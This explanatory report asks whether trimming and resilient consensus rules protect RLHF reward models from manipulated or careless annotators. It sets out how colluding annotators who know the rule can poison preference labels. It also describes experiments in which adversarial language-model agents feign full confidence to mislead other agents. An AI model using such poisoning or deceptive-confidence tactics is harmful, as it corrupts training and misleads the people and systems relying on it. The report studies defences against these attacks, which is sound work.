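# Trimming extreme preference labels: does resilient consensus theory protect reward models from manipulated annotators?

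## What are preference labels, and how could annotators manipulate a reward model?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgements of its answers. Developers use it for qualities that no automatic check can reliably assess, such as whether an explanation is clear or a reply to an upset user has the right tone. The judgements come from annotators, who are usually contractors, and most are comparisons. An annotator reads a prompt and two answers to it, then states which answer is better, and this statement is called a preference label.

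Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, divides the method into three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then collect preference labels and use them to train a second model, the reward model, which scores an answer to a prompt higher if people would probably prefer it. Finally, the language model writes new answers, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring answers more likely. Nobody compares most of these new answers by hand, so the reward model applies whatever it learned from the labels, including mistakes, to prompts and answers that no annotator saw. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) points out that some methods, such as Direct Preference Optimization, train the language model directly on the labels without a separate reward model. These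 methods still depend on the same labels.

AI models now supply many of the comparisons that people once made. According to Lambert, AI-made preference labels perform about as well as human ones in academic work, but the leading laboratories still treat their human labels as a competitive advantage. They buy these labels from specialised vendors, who deliver them in weekly batches, and expect to discard a good part of the early batches for poor quality. *Inside ‘Project Lily’* (Cox, 2026) describes one such operation at OpenAI, where hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT prompts, summarise what the user seems to want, and then rate and critique a set of generated responses. Anthropic confirmed that it also uses human review.

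### From labels to rewards

The usual bridge from comparisons to scores is the Bradley–Terry model, which the statisticians Bradley and Terry published in 1952. Write r(A) and r(B) for the rewards of two answers to the same prompt. The model assumes that

$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

The right-hand side is the logistic function of the gap between the two rewards. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and the probability approaches one as the gap grows. Adding five points to both rewards leaves the gap, and therefore the probability, unchanged. Training adjusts the rewards to make the collected labels as probable as possible. This is a form of logistic regression on reward differences, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes.

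Suppose ten annotators compare A with B and seven prefer A. The vote share of A, the fraction of labels in its favour, is 70%. If nothing else constrains the two rewards, the best fit is the gap at which the formula returns exactly 0.7. Solving for it gives

$$r(A) - r(B) = \ln\frac{0.7}{0.3} \approx 0.85$$

If two of the seven switch to B, A's vote share falls to 50% and the gap falls to zero. If a third switches, the gap becomes −0.41 and training pushes the AI system towards B.

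The same formula gives some labels more weight than others. When an item (one pair of answers to compare) has ten labels, a drop from nine votes to eight lowers the fitted gap by 0.81, while a drop from five to four lowers it by only 0.41. One vote against a near-unanimous group therefore moves the gap about twice as far as one vote on an evenly split item. These figures are only approximate for a real reward model, which is a neural network that fits all items at once with shared parameters. It rarely matches any single vote share exactly, and a label on one item also shifts the scores of similar answers elsewhere.

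The 70% could come from ten people who all lean mildly towards A and would each pick it seven times out of ten, or from a population in which 70% firmly want A and 30% just as firmly want B. The Bradley–Terry model assigns the same gap of 0.85 in both cases.

Annotators can also give ratings, which score a single answer on a numerical scale. In the lecture *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, Lambert illustrates the difference with an annotator who gives one sentence about Paris four points out of five and separately judges the second of two other answers to be better. Graded comparisons fall between the two formats. Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale that ran from "A is much better" to "B is much better" and didn't allow ties, but the researchers kept only the direction for training the reward model. According to Lambert, almost everyone does the same and keeps ratings separately.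 The typical label in a training set therefore has two possible values, and a vote for B can't stand out from other votes for B the way a rating of 1 stands out among 7s.

### Four kinds of annotator

Go back to the ten annotators and the three who chose B. They may have chosen it for quite different reasons.

Honest annotators report what they think. On many items they mostly agree, so an honest label is also a majority label. Other items are contested, meaning that honest annotators disagree about them, and some sincere labels end up in the minority. Whether an annotator dissents depends on the item as much as on the person. The same annotator can agree with everyone else about grammar and with almost nobody about how blunt medical advice should be. Lambert considers it an open question whether developers should treat such disagreement as noise or as information.

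Careless annotators have no aim, and their labels carry little information. In the simplest case they choose by coin toss, which does limited harm. Suppose 80% of attentive annotators prefer A, which implies a gap of 1.39. If a quarter of the whole group tosses coins, A's vote share drops to 72.5% and the gap to 0.97. A stays ahead in expectation unless everyone tosses coins.

Manipulated annotators choose their labels to steer the result, alone or with others. If that same quarter all vote for B, A's share drops to 60% and the gap to 0.41. If only 60% of the attentive annotators had preferred A, the same bloc would have reduced A's share to 45%, and B would have won.

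Careless annotation is not purely random, which makes it hard to dismiss as harmless noise. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examined two RLHF datasets and found that annotators' inconsistency leans in particular directions, so it does not cancel out. Removing the most inconsistent annotators flipped the majority verdict on whether something was harmful for 18.6% of prompts and moved mean ratings by more than 13 points on a 100-point scale. These changes show how much the results depend on which annotators are included, but they do not establish that the filtered verdicts are correct.

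Another unclear case appears in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback* (Bukharin, Hong and colleagues, 2024), where an untrained annotator prefers a household robot that finishes its task quickly but might break the furniture. The annotator is sincere and attentive, but the developer still wouldn't want the label. The paper's method adds a correction term to the reward gap of each comparison, which is zero for most labels and large for a few bad ones. The formula treats honest mistakes and deliberate lies the same way, which is reasonable because a single label isn't enough to tell them apart.

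### The threat, stated exactly

The attack comes from a limited number of manipulated annotators, who may give any label on any item they receive. They may agree on a plan beforehand, and they may know how the developer combines labels, including how many it discards. They cannot alter other people's labels or change the answers they are shown. For each item, n is the number of labels and F is the maximum number of bad labels the developer assumes are among them. Careless labels also count towards F, because a defence that works against any labels also works against random ones.

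Other papers define the threat slightly differently. The attacker in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (2026) also works on a fixed dataset and cannot create new pairs of answers. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) holds the examples fixed too, but its dishonest annotators answer as though following some other, internally coherent set of preferences. This report considers a wider threat, since a manipulated annotator's answers need not be coherent. Bukharin and colleagues limit the number of corrupted labels in the dataset, regardless of who gave them. This differs from limiting the number of manipulated annotators, because one person may label a thousand items.

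Assuming that attackers know the rule gives them an advantage they may not have, because companies try to keep their checks secret. According to an internal document that Cox obtained, contractors who review others' work for OpenAI are told not to reveal why they suspect someone of using AI, because that would make it easier to hide. But a defence that depends on secrecy is weak when a project has more than ten thousand contractors, as some of OpenAI's do.

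### Who would do this?

*People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) describes a contractor for various AI companies who sometimes picked the worst response on purpose, to sabotage the training. At other times, the contractor said, they "pay zero attention to the results and choose randomly". The same annotator can therefore be malicious at some times and careless at others, so a scheme that permanently assigns each annotator to one category will misclassify some of this contractor's labels.

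In most of the misconduct the same article describes, contractors pasted in AI output because the work was tedious, and lost their jobs when reviewers noticed. That looks like carelessness, but if many annotators give their comparisons to the same chatbot, their labels will tend to lean the same way even if the annotators never coordinated. In a similar earlier case, Futurism drew on internal documents that the magazine *Inc.* obtained from the data-labelling company Scale AI's project for training Google's AI. It reported that contributors flooded the project with gibberish, false information and AI-generated text between March 2023 and April 2024, and that many of them were paid anyway.

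None of these people belonged to a group that had agreed on a common set of labels. The threat model includes coordination as a worst case, and the motives for it come more from researchers' reasoning than from documented cases. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest that labellers might misreport their preferences to amplify narratives that favour their own views. Bukharin and colleagues imagine annotators for a content-moderation system marking hate speech as acceptable. Neither aim seems far-fetched for a system that hundreds of millions of people consult, and a lone annotator may be enough under some rules. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, for one published method of combining labellers' preferences, a single strategic labeller can in the worst case make the resulting AI system almost arbitrarily bad. The labeller does this by exaggerating a preference about a feature of the answers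 that nobody, including the labeller, cares about. The theorem does not show how far manipulated labels shift reward models in experiments.

The saboteur whom Cox interviewed doubted that the sabotage made much difference, since hundreds of others were rating too. Averaging usually works for this reason, because a few bad labels have little effect among many good ones. It works less well when the bad values are extreme or all push the average in the same direction.

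### The trimmed mean

A standard remedy in statistics is the trimmed mean, which removes the F largest and F smallest of n values and averages the remaining n − 2F.

Suppose five annotators rate one answer on a ten-point scale. Four are honest and give 6, 7, 7 and 8, which average 7. The fifth wants the answer to fail and gives it a 1, which lowers the plain average to 5.8. With F = 1, trimming removes the lowest and highest ratings, 1 and 8, and the remaining 6, 7 and 7 average 6.67. If the fifth annotator instead wanted to promote the answer and gave it a 10, the plain average would be 7.6 and the trimmed mean 7.33. The fifth annotator can therefore move the plain average across a range of 1.8 points, but the trimmed mean across only 0.67. If the scale had no upper limit, a rating of 1,000 would raise the plain average above 200 and leave the trimmed mean at 7.33.

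To use trimming, the developer only needs an upper limit, F, on the number of bad values, and does not have to find out who is lying or why. If n is larger than 2F, every value that survives lies within the honest range, the interval between the smallest and largest honest values. This is because at most F bad values can lie above the largest honest one, and trimming removes the top F. The same holds at the bottom. A manipulated annotator can still get a value past the filter, but only one within the honest range. Trimming also discards some honest data, such as the 8 in the first example.

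Resilient consensus theory covers networks of agents that must agree on a value even though some of them report false ones. It builds on this trimming step and establishes how many such agents a network can tolerate. Preference labels differ from the values in these networks because annotators give them only once, they usually take one of two values, and honest people disagree about them. Can trimming with the theory's thresholds still protect a reward model from a limited number of manipulated or careless annotators? If trimming individual labels doesn't, does it work better to trim whole annotators, or the reward models fitted to their labels?

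## How does resilient consensus filter out bad agents, and what does it guarantee?

In the rating example, one developer collects all five numbers and trims them. Resilient consensus deals with networks that have no such collector. Each agent, which might be a sensor, a robot or a computer, starts with a number, such as a temperature reading. It can exchange numbers only with its neighbours, the agents it is directly linked to. Over many rounds, the honest agents must converge on one number without knowing which agents send false numbers.

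If every agent in a connected network is honest, the agents can reach agreement by repeatedly replacing each number with the average of that agent's own number and its neighbours'. But a single dishonest agent can control the result. For example, if four honest agents hold 2, 4, 6 and 8, everyone hears everyone, and a fifth agent sends 100 in every round, plain averaging takes the honest agents to 24 after one round, 39.2 after two, 51.4 after three and eventually to 100. The fifth agent has only a fifth of the weight in each average, but repeated averaging lets it determine the final value. LeBlanc, Zhang and colleagues (2013) point out in *Resilient Asymptotic Consensus in Robust Networks* that an agent can take over a whole network just by never changing its number.

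### Byzantine generals and approximate agreement

Computer scientists first studied the problem for decisions rather than numbers. In *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (1982), Lamport, Shostak and Pease imagined generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a battle plan by messenger, although some may be traitors. They showed that with oral messages, the loyal generals can agree if and only if they make up more than two-thirds of the total. Researchers still use "Byzantine" for an agent that may do anything, including telling different neighbours different things.

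Two honest agents can't be sure of reaching agreement when a third agent lies. *Iterative Approximate Byzantine Consensus in Arbitrary Directed Graphs* (Vaidya, Tseng and Liang, 2012) gives a short argument for this, which is easier to follow with numbers. Suppose honest agent A holds 0, honest agent B holds 10, and the liar, C, sends −5 to A and 15 to B. A has heard −5 and 10 and knows that either sender might be lying. If C is the liar, the honest range runs from 0 to 10, so A must not go below 0. If B is the liar, the honest range runs from −5 to 0, so A must not go above 0. A therefore stays at 0. B stays at 10 by the same reasoning, so the next round starts exactly where this one did. The argument still holds if A, B and C are each replaced by a group of F agents, so tolerating F liars requires more than 3F agents in total.

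In *Reaching Approximate Agreement in the Presence of Faults*, Dolev, Lynch and colleagues (1985) moved from decisions to real numbers, with clock synchronisation and sensor readings in mind. They required only that the honest agents end up within some small distance of one another, at values inside the range of their starting numbers. In each round, every agent discards the F largest and F smallest numbers it received, takes the smallest remaining number and every F-th one after it, and averages those. With at least 3F + 1 agents, the gap between the highest and lowest honest number at least halves in every round. Honest readings spread over 100 degrees would therefore lie within one degree of each other after seven rounds. The gap shrinks faster when there are fewer liars. With ten agents and F = 1, for example, each round divides it by at least eight.

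This method assumes that every agent receives information from every other agent, which is rarely true of sensors scattered across a field. Other methods could handle sparser networks, but according to LeBlanc and colleagues, they tended to need a lot of computation and to require agents to have information about the network beyond their neighbours, such as its independent routes.

### The W-MSR rule

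LeBlanc and colleagues wanted a rule that needs only local information. Theirs is W-MSR, short for Weighted Mean-Subsequence-Reduced, and an agent that follows it has to know only F and the numbers its neighbours send. In each round, every honest agent does the following:

1. It collects its neighbours' numbers and sorts them.
2. Among the numbers strictly larger than its own, it discards the F largest, or all of them if there are fewer than F. It does the same with the numbers strictly smaller than its own.
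3. It moves to a weighted average of its own number and the ones that remain.

Write x_i[t] for the number that agent i holds in round t, J_i for the set containing agent i and its neighbours, and R_i[t] for the neighbours whose numbers it has just discarded. The update is

$$x_i[t+1] = \sum_{j \in J_i \setminus R_i[t]} w_{ij}[t]\, x_j[t]$$

Here x_j[t] is the number that agent i received from agent j. The weights w_ij[t] add up to 1, and each stays above some fixed positive minimum, because agents may never agree if the weights they give each other keep shrinking. The simplest choice is equal weights, where agent i, with d_i neighbours, gives its own number and each number it kept the weight 1/(1 + d_i − |R_i[t]|). Here |R_i[t]| is how many numbers it discarded.

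Unlike in an ordinary trimmed mean, an agent never discards its own number. Older rules of this family could discard it when it was extreme, which removed the one number the agent knew to be honest. Because each agent keeps its own number, two agents who look at the same list may discard different entries. Later work extended the filter from single numbers to matrices to find unreliable crowd workers.

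Now apply the rule, with F = 1 and equal weights, to the agents that plain averaging led to 100.

| The agent holds | It discards | It averages | It now holds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 2, 4, 6, 8 | 5 |
| 4 | 2 and 100 | 4, 6, 8 | 6 |
| 6 | 2 and 100 | 4, 6, 8 | 6 |
| 8 | 2 and 100 | 4, 6, 8 | 6 |

The agent that holds 2 has no neighbour with a lower value, so it discards no low values. In the second round, the three agents at 6 discard the 5 and the 100 and stay at 6, while the agent at 5 averages 5, 6, 6 and 6 and moves to 5.75. Its distance from the others falls by three quarters each round, so all four converge to 6.

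That is inside the honest range of 2 to 8, but the honest mean is 5. Every agent discarded the 100, but it still moved the result because it took the discarded place at the top that would otherwise have gone to the honest 8. The honest 2 therefore dropped out of three averages with nothing to balance it. Had the liar sent −100, the agents would have converged to 4. The liar can move the result slightly further by sending 8 in every round, which is a normal value in this group. The agents then end up at about 6.17.

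### Safety and agreement

LeBlanc and colleagues require both safety and agreement. Safety means that every honest agent's number always stays within the range of the honest agents' starting numbers. Agreement means that all honest agents' numbers converge to the same limit. Together, they place that limit within the honest starting range. *Resilient Consensus with Multi-hop Communication* (2022) defines safety more loosely, requiring only that the numbers stay within some bounded interval determined by the honest starting values.

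W-MSR is safe in any network, as long as no honest agent has more than F liars among its neighbours. As with the trimmed mean, step 2 removes every number outside the current honest range, so averaging the rest can't move an agent outside it. This argument requires only one round, but agreement depends on which agents are linked and takes many rounds, which preference labels never get.

The usefulness of the safety guarantee depends on how far apart the honest agents' initial values are. LeBlanc and colleagues justify the guarantee with the example of a network of sensors that all measure the same thing. If the working sensors read between 19 and 21 degrees, any value in that range is a decent estimate, so it hardly matters if a bad agent influenced the result.

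It matters more when the honest range is wide, as their simulation illustrates. They gave 14 agents starting numbers and made the best-connected one malicious. Under plain averaging, that agent pulled the others outside their starting range and stopped them from agreeing. Under W-MSR with F = 1, the honest agents agreed inside that range. But the malicious agent could still bring them to any value between 0 and 1, the limits of the honest starting numbers, by starting at that value and never moving, and the definition counts this as a success.

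### Why a well-connected network can still fail

The traditional measure of a network's resilience is its connectivity, roughly the smallest number of agents whose removal would split it in two. If the connectivity is 2F or less, F liars can disrupt consensus whatever method the honest agents use. If it is at least 2F + 1 and each liar has to send everyone the same number, some methods succeed, but they require agents to know about more than their own neighbourhood. High connectivity guarantees very little for W-MSR.

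LeBlanc and colleagues give an example with eight agents in two groups of four. Each agent is linked to all the others in its own group and to exactly two in the other group. The network's connectivity is 5, which is 2F + 1 for F = 2. If one group starts at 0 and the other at 10, each agent at 0 receives two 10s and discards both as the two most extreme values above its own. Each agent at 10 likewise discards the two 0s it receives. No agent ever changes its value, even though none of them is lying.

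*Robustness of Complex Networks with Implications for Consensus and Contagion* (Zhang, Fata and Sundaram, 2012) describes a network of two groups of 50 agents, where each agent is linked to everyone in its own group and to one agent in the other. Disconnecting this network would require removing 50 agents, yet W-MSR with F = 1 leaves the two groups stuck at their starting numbers.

The groups in both examples have plenty of contact, but it is spread so thinly that no agent hears from enough outsiders for any of their values to survive its filter. Robustness measures contact with outsiders at the level of individual agents. A network is r-robust if, for any two non-overlapping groups of agents, at least one group contains an agent with r or more neighbours outside that group. The eight-agent network is only 2-robust, and the network of 100 is only 1-robust.

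An r-robust network can still depend on very few agents to carry news between groups. In another of LeBlanc and colleagues' examples, which is 3-robust, one can pick two groups in which only a single agent each has three outside neighbours. If those two agents are the liars and F is 2, they simply hold on to their starting numbers, and everyone else in the two groups stays put as well. A stricter property therefore counts the well-informed agents too. A network is (r,s)-robust if any two separate groups meet at least one of these conditions:

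- every agent in one of the groups has at least r neighbours outside that group;
- the two groups together contain at least s agents with at least r neighbours outside their own group.

With s = 1, this is the same as being r-robust.

The gap between connectivity and robustness may be narrower in practice than these examples suggest. Zhang and colleagues found that the two coincide in several standard models of random networks. For example, if each pair of agents has a link with some fixed probability, the network becomes r-robust at about the same density at which it becomes r-connected. Networks like the two groups of 50 are unusual but hard to rule out, because checking whether a network is r-robust is coNP-complete for any r of 2 or more, so no known method does it efficiently for all large networks.

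### How many liars can a network tolerate?

The guarantees depend on where the bad agents can be and what they can do. The F-total model allows at most F bad agents in the whole network. The F-local model allows at most F among the neighbours of any honest agent, so a large network can contain many bad agents if they are far enough apart. Malicious agents can send any value but must send the same one to all their neighbours, while Byzantine agents can send different values to different neighbours. Agents that broadcast by radio can only be malicious in this sense, but private links make Byzantine behaviour possible.

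| Limit on liars | Same number to everyone? | What W-MSR needs in order to reach agreement |
|---|---|---|
| F-total | Yes | An (F+1, F+1)-robust network: necessary and sufficient |
| F-local | Yes | A (2F+1)-robust network is sufficient; an (F+1)-robust one is necessary |
| F-total or F-local | No | The honest agents and the links among them form an (F+1)-robust network: necessary and sufficient |

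A (2F+1)-robust network also meets the condition in the last row, because removing the liars takes at most F neighbours from each honest agent. This is why Lee and Panagou (2025), in *Minimal Construction of Graphs with Maximum Robustness*, state the (2F+1) condition for Byzantine agents. Vaidya and colleagues' argument about A, B and C implies that no network with fewer than 3F + 1 agents can withstand F Byzantine ones.

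If the honest agents never agreed, one group of them would hold the highest numbers and another the lowest. In a (2F+1)-robust network, some agent in one of these groups, say the high one, has at least 2F + 1 neighbours outside its group. At most F of those neighbours are bad agents, so at least F + 1 are honest and hold lower numbers. The filter removes at most F lower numbers, so at least one of the honest ones remains and pulls the agent's number down. This repeats until the two groups meet.

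The F-total condition requires that at least F + 1 agents across the two groups each have at least F + 1 neighbours outside their own group, or that every agent in one of the groups does. Only F agents in the network are dishonest, so at least one of these well-connected agents is honest, and it can't filter out everything it receives from outside its group. If a network doesn't meet the condition, an attacker can take over exactly the agents that would have passed information between the groups.

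These are all worst-case results, so a network that fails the test may well survive F liars in other positions. Pirani, Mitra and Sundaram (2022), in *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience*, illustrate the general point with a network that depends on one particular agent. A random fault hits that agent with probability 1/n, but an attacker will target it.

A complete network, in which every agent hears every other, is ⌈n/2⌉-robust for n agents, where the brackets mean rounding up. No network of that size can be more robust. Lee and Panagou note that W-MSR can then tolerate at most ⌈n/2⌉ − 1 malicious agents, or just under half. The five agents in the worked example could therefore withstand two liars that send everyone the same number, but only one that sends different agents different numbers, because tolerating two of that kind would require seven agents.

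Near that limit, the guarantee becomes fairly weak. Suppose three honest agents hold 2, 4 and 6, two liars always send 100, and F is 2. The agent at 6 discards both 100s and both honest numbers below its own, so it never moves. The other two also discard the 100s and climb towards 6. The honest agents agree on a value within their original range, but the liars have pushed that value to the top of the range.

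### Tests on groups of language models

W-MSR assumes that honest agents do their arithmetic exactly. In 2026, several groups tried the same ideas on language models, which follow rules far less reliably.

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested models without any filter. Groups of 4, 8 or 16 agents, running Qwen3 models with 8 or 14 billion parameters, each started with a number between 0 and 50 and had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of the honest starting numbers. Even with no liars present, only 41.6% of 600 runs succeeded. The larger model succeeded in 67.4% of its runs and the smaller in 15.8%, and success fell from 46.6% in groups of four to 33.3% in groups of sixteen. Merely mentioning in the prompt that liars might exist reduced the larger model's success from 75.4% to 59.1%. When real liars were added to eight honest agents, the group usually ran out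 of time and seldom settled on a corrupted number, so agreement, in the terms used above, failed much more often than safety.

*Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI* (Anand and Pappas, 2026) added the filter. Fifteen honest agents, all running the small model Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, had to agree on a whole number between 0 and 50 in a complete network. The researchers tried to split the honest agents by giving some liars a target at the high end of the scale and others a target at the low end. In the filtered runs, a program used the older kind of filter, which removes the F highest and F lowest proposals from the whole list, before an honest agent saw it. The model then chose its next number freely.

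Without the filter, groups often failed to agree even where, in theory, some method would succeed. With it, they agreed in close to 100% of 30 runs at each number of liars. Other batches of ten runs varied the temperature, which controls how random a model's output is. At the highest of three temperatures, unfiltered groups with two or four liars never agreed, while filtered groups agreed in 100% of runs with two liars and 90% with four. Unfiltered groups with six or nine liars still failed when given 30 rounds instead of 10.

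These runs set F to the true number of liars, which nobody would know in practice. Anand and Pappas therefore also fixed F at 6 and varied the real number:

| Real number of liars | Agreement without the filter | Agreement with F = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60% | 100% |
| 2 | 30% | 100% |
| 4 | 20% | 100% |

Each figure comes from ten runs, so the percentages are rough; in another batch at the same temperature, unfiltered groups with two liars agreed only 10% of the time. The pattern is still clear, and setting F too high didn't reduce agreement here. With no liars and F = 6, the filter throws out twelve honest numbers and leaves each agent with two or three from the middle of the list. Agents agree easily when they all see nearly the same few numbers. But they had no preference about which number won, and a run counted as a success whenever the honest agents finished on the same number, even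 if it was outside the honest range. The experiment therefore measured only agreement, and discarding honest opinions had no downside in this game.

The filter also kept working when there were more liars than the 3F + 1 limit allows. Anand and Pappas explain that exceeding the limit means only that some sufficiently clever adversary could succeed, and theirs wasn't clever enough. Another reason is that their liars broadcast the same number to everybody, so the looser threshold for malicious agents applies. Under that threshold, fifteen honest agents in a complete network can withstand up to fourteen liars. The liars also didn't know about the filter. They pushed towards the ends of the scale, and trimming removes extreme values. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a liar who proposes numbers inside the honest range could evade the filter. The near-perfect scores are therefore good evidence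 that trimming stops crude liars, but they don't show how well it would work against liars who try to avoid being trimmed.

The filter made little difference in a sparser network that met the theoretical condition for up to four liars, because unfiltered groups already agreed most of the time.

Most questions put to language models don't have numerical answers, so there are no highest and lowest values to trim. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2026) instead has each agent score its own and its neighbours' answers between 0 and 1. The agent then discards up to F of the lowest-scoring neighbours' answers, but only those that score below its own, and revises its answer using the rest. It trims only the low end because a high score isn't suspicious. The method guarantees that every surviving answer scores at least as high as the worst-scoring answer from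 a reliable agent, which replaces the guarantee of staying within the honest range. The agent doing the filtering assigns the scores, so the guarantee depends on how well that agent judges answers.

The main experiments used seven agents: four strong models, two weaker ones that counted as faulty, and one adversary. F was 3, and the agents talked for six rounds. The filter was compared with CP-WBFT, an earlier method that relies on the confidence each agent reports for itself. On 100 competition-style mathematics problems, the majority of honest agents ended up with the right answer 78–79% of the time with the filter and 38–49% with CP-WBFT. On the AIME 2025 mathematics competition, the figures were 77–83% and zero. CP-WBFT is a weak baseline here because the adversary exploited its reliance on self-reported confidence by always claiming full confidence.

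The results are mixed against a more demanding baseline, the strong agents working alone. On MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, discussion through the filter raised the strong agents' accuracy from 68% to 71–72% and the weak agents' from 42–44% to 55–60%. On AIME 2025, the strong agents lost five to ten points. In a test with four GPT-5.6-sol agents and three adversaries, the strong agents solved every problem in the HMMT-25 competition before discussion and 93% afterwards. They would have dropped to 10% with CP-WBFT, so the filter prevented most of the damage, but they would have done better by ignoring their neighbours.

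Lee and colleagues tested only groups of seven or nine agents and only one kind of adversary, which presented a weaker model's answers with false confidence. They also note that, whatever the value of F, an agent confident in a wrong answer will give its neighbours' correct answers low scores, discard them, and stay wrong.

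## What is left of the guarantee when labels are collected once and pooled?

Annotators who rate AI answers have little in common with the agents in a consensus network. Each annotator rates an item once, without seeing the others' ratings, and the developer then pools all the ratings.

| | Resilient consensus | Pooled ratings |
|---|---|---|
| State | Each agent holds a number that changes | Each annotator gives a rating that stays as it is |
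| Repeated updates | Many rounds | None |
| Network | Agents hear only their neighbours | Everyone reports to the developer, and nobody hears anyone else |
| Own value as anchor | An honest agent trusts its own number and never discards it | The developer has no rating of its own |
| Who aggregates | Every honest agent separately | One trusted developer |
| What counts as success | Honest agents reach the same number, anywhere in the honest range | The pooled rating is close to what the honest annotators think |

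W-MSR needs many rounds and a well-connected network to reach agreement, but the developer gets it automatically because pooling leaves only one rating per item. Graph robustness also becomes irrelevant, because annotators don't filter each other's ratings or adjust their own towards them. Links between annotators would matter only if they began revising their ratings, and then the developer would lose their independent opinions.

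A developer who pools labels has no trusted value to compare them with. *Fixing by Mixing* (Allouah, Gupta and colleagues, 2023) describes the same gap in distributed machine learning, where a central server combines updates from many computers. In an earlier filter for networks without a server, each honest computer compares incoming updates with its own, but a server has no reliable update to use for this comparison. The developer therefore has to use an even older filter, which removes F values from each end of the whole list.

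### What survives

Safety still holds, because it does not depend on a network or a second round. If n is at least 2F + 1, at least one rating survives trimming. If a surviving rating were higher than every honest rating, the F ratings trimmed from the top would also be higher than every honest rating. That would require F + 1 manipulated ratings, but there are at most F. The same argument applies at the bottom, so every surviving rating, and therefore their average, lies between the lowest and highest honest ratings.

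When n is exactly 2F + 1, only the median remains. *AutoPilot* (2026) applies this case of the argument to servers that pool performance reports, though some servers may falsify theirs.

Counting more carefully shows where in the honest range the result can fall. Suppose exactly F ratings are bad. Write x₁ ≤ … ≤ xₙ for all the ratings in order and h₁ ≤ … ≤ hₙ₋F for the honest ones. At most F of the k lowest ratings are bad, so at least k − F are honest, and x_k can't be below the honest rating in position k − F. Adding bad ratings to the honest ones also can't raise the k-th lowest. For every position that survives trimming, this gives

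$$h_{k-F} \le x_k \le h_k$$

The trimmed mean averages the ratings at these positions, so it lies between the average of the n − 2F lowest honest ratings and the average of the n − 2F highest. At worst, F manipulated annotators can therefore have the same effect as deleting the F highest or F lowest honest ratings. They do this by giving the lowest possible rating, so that trimming removes their ratings along with the F highest honest ones, or by doing the reverse.

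No rule can guarantee a pooled rating within the range of the honest ratings if half the ratings are bad. Suppose three of six annotators give a 2 and the other three give a 5. Either trio could be the honest one, and no pooled rating can equal both 2 and 5.

### Why the limit is a half and not a third

Agents who may face Byzantine liars must number more than 3F, while the developer needs only more than 2F ratings. The agents need the extra F because a liar can tell different agents different things, which is known as equivocation. As Pirani and colleagues explain, an agent may reliably receive a neighbour's number and still not know what that neighbour told everyone else. *Byzantine Consensus under Local Broadcast Model* (2019) cites a result by Rabin and Ben-Or that 2F + 1 agents are necessary and sufficient when every message reaches everyone.

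In the earlier impossibility argument, agent A held 0, agent B held 10, and the liar C kept them apart by sending −5 to A and 15 to B. If all three report to one collector, C has to choose a single number. The median is 10 if C reports 15 and 0 if C reports −5. Both values are in the honest range, but C still decides which end of that range becomes the result.

Networks can reach the same limit with digital signatures, because agents who forward signed messages to each other can catch anyone who signed two versions. *Optimal Clock Synchronization with Signatures* (2022) uses this to give a method for approximate agreement that tolerates any minority of liars. According to *Efficient Synchronous Byzantine Consensus* (2017), the one-third limit returns if there are no signatures or if messages can arrive arbitrarily late. A developer with a single database avoids both problems. The higher limit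 matters for small groups. With five ratings per item, the developer can tolerate two bad ones instead of one, and with three ratings, one instead of none.

### The breakdown point

Without a network, the developer has to estimate a typical value from a list with some wrong entries, which is an old problem in statistics. Statisticians measure how well a method resists such entries by its finite-sample breakdown point, which Donoho and Huber introduced in 1983. It is the smallest fraction of the values that someone must replace to move the estimate arbitrarily far.

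A single corrupted value can move the plain mean arbitrarily far, so its breakdown point is 1/n. *Multidimensional trimming based on projection depth* gives (F + 1)/n for a mean that trims F values from each end. With seven values and F = 2, that is 3/7, while the median of seven values has a breakdown point of 4/7. As n grows, the median's breakdown point approaches one half. *Robust machine learning by median-of-means* (2017) notes that this is the best possible for methods whose estimate shifts by the same amount as the data. This condition excludes rules such as "always answer 3", which nobody can manipulate but which ignore the ratings. The threshold of 2F + 1 is therefore the same limit as the breakdown point of one half.

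Ratings complicate this because no estimate can move arbitrarily far on a scale from 1 to 5. *Trimming Stability Selection increases variable selection robustness* (2021) reports that statisticians have disagreed over whether reaching the edge of a bounded range should count as breakdown. Changing one of seven ratings on this scale can move the plain mean by at most 4/7 of a point, so the plain mean is much less fragile here than its breakdown point suggests. Trimming is therefore useful only if it produces smaller errors than the plain mean, and it doesn't always do so.

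### What the guarantee is worth with seven annotators

Suppose F is 2 and seven annotators each rate two answers, A and B. Two of the annotators are manipulated and want A to lose to B.

| | Honest ratings | False ratings | Honest mean | Plain mean | Trimmed mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answer A | 3, 4, 4, 4, 5 | 1, 1 | 4 | 3.14 | 3.67 |
| Answer B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | 5, 5 | 3 | 3.57 | 4 |

For answer A, trimming removes both 1s, a 4 and the 5, which cuts the error from 0.86 to 0.33. For answer B, it removes two of the three 5s and the honest 1 and 2, leaving 3, 4 and 5, and the error rises from 0.57 to 1. Both trimmed means are as far from the honest mean as the guarantee allows.

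The difference comes from how much the honest annotators disagree. False ratings shift the plain mean more the further they are from the honest mean, and the scale limits that distance. With trimming, the error depends on which honest ratings the attackers can get removed, and losing two matters more when honest opinions cover the whole scale.

Honest annotators prefer A by one point, but the plain means put B ahead by 0.43 and the trimmed means by 0.33. Every rating that survived trimming lies in the honest range for its answer, so both pooled ratings satisfy the consensus guarantee, yet a reward model trained on them would learn the wrong order. If we know only that each pooled rating lies in its honest range, the right order is guaranteed only when the two ranges don't overlap. The sharper bound above can guarantee it even when they do, provided that the n − 2F lowest honest ratings of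 the better answer average more than the n − 2F highest of the worse one. Here those averages are 3.67 and 4, so the right order isn't guaranteed.

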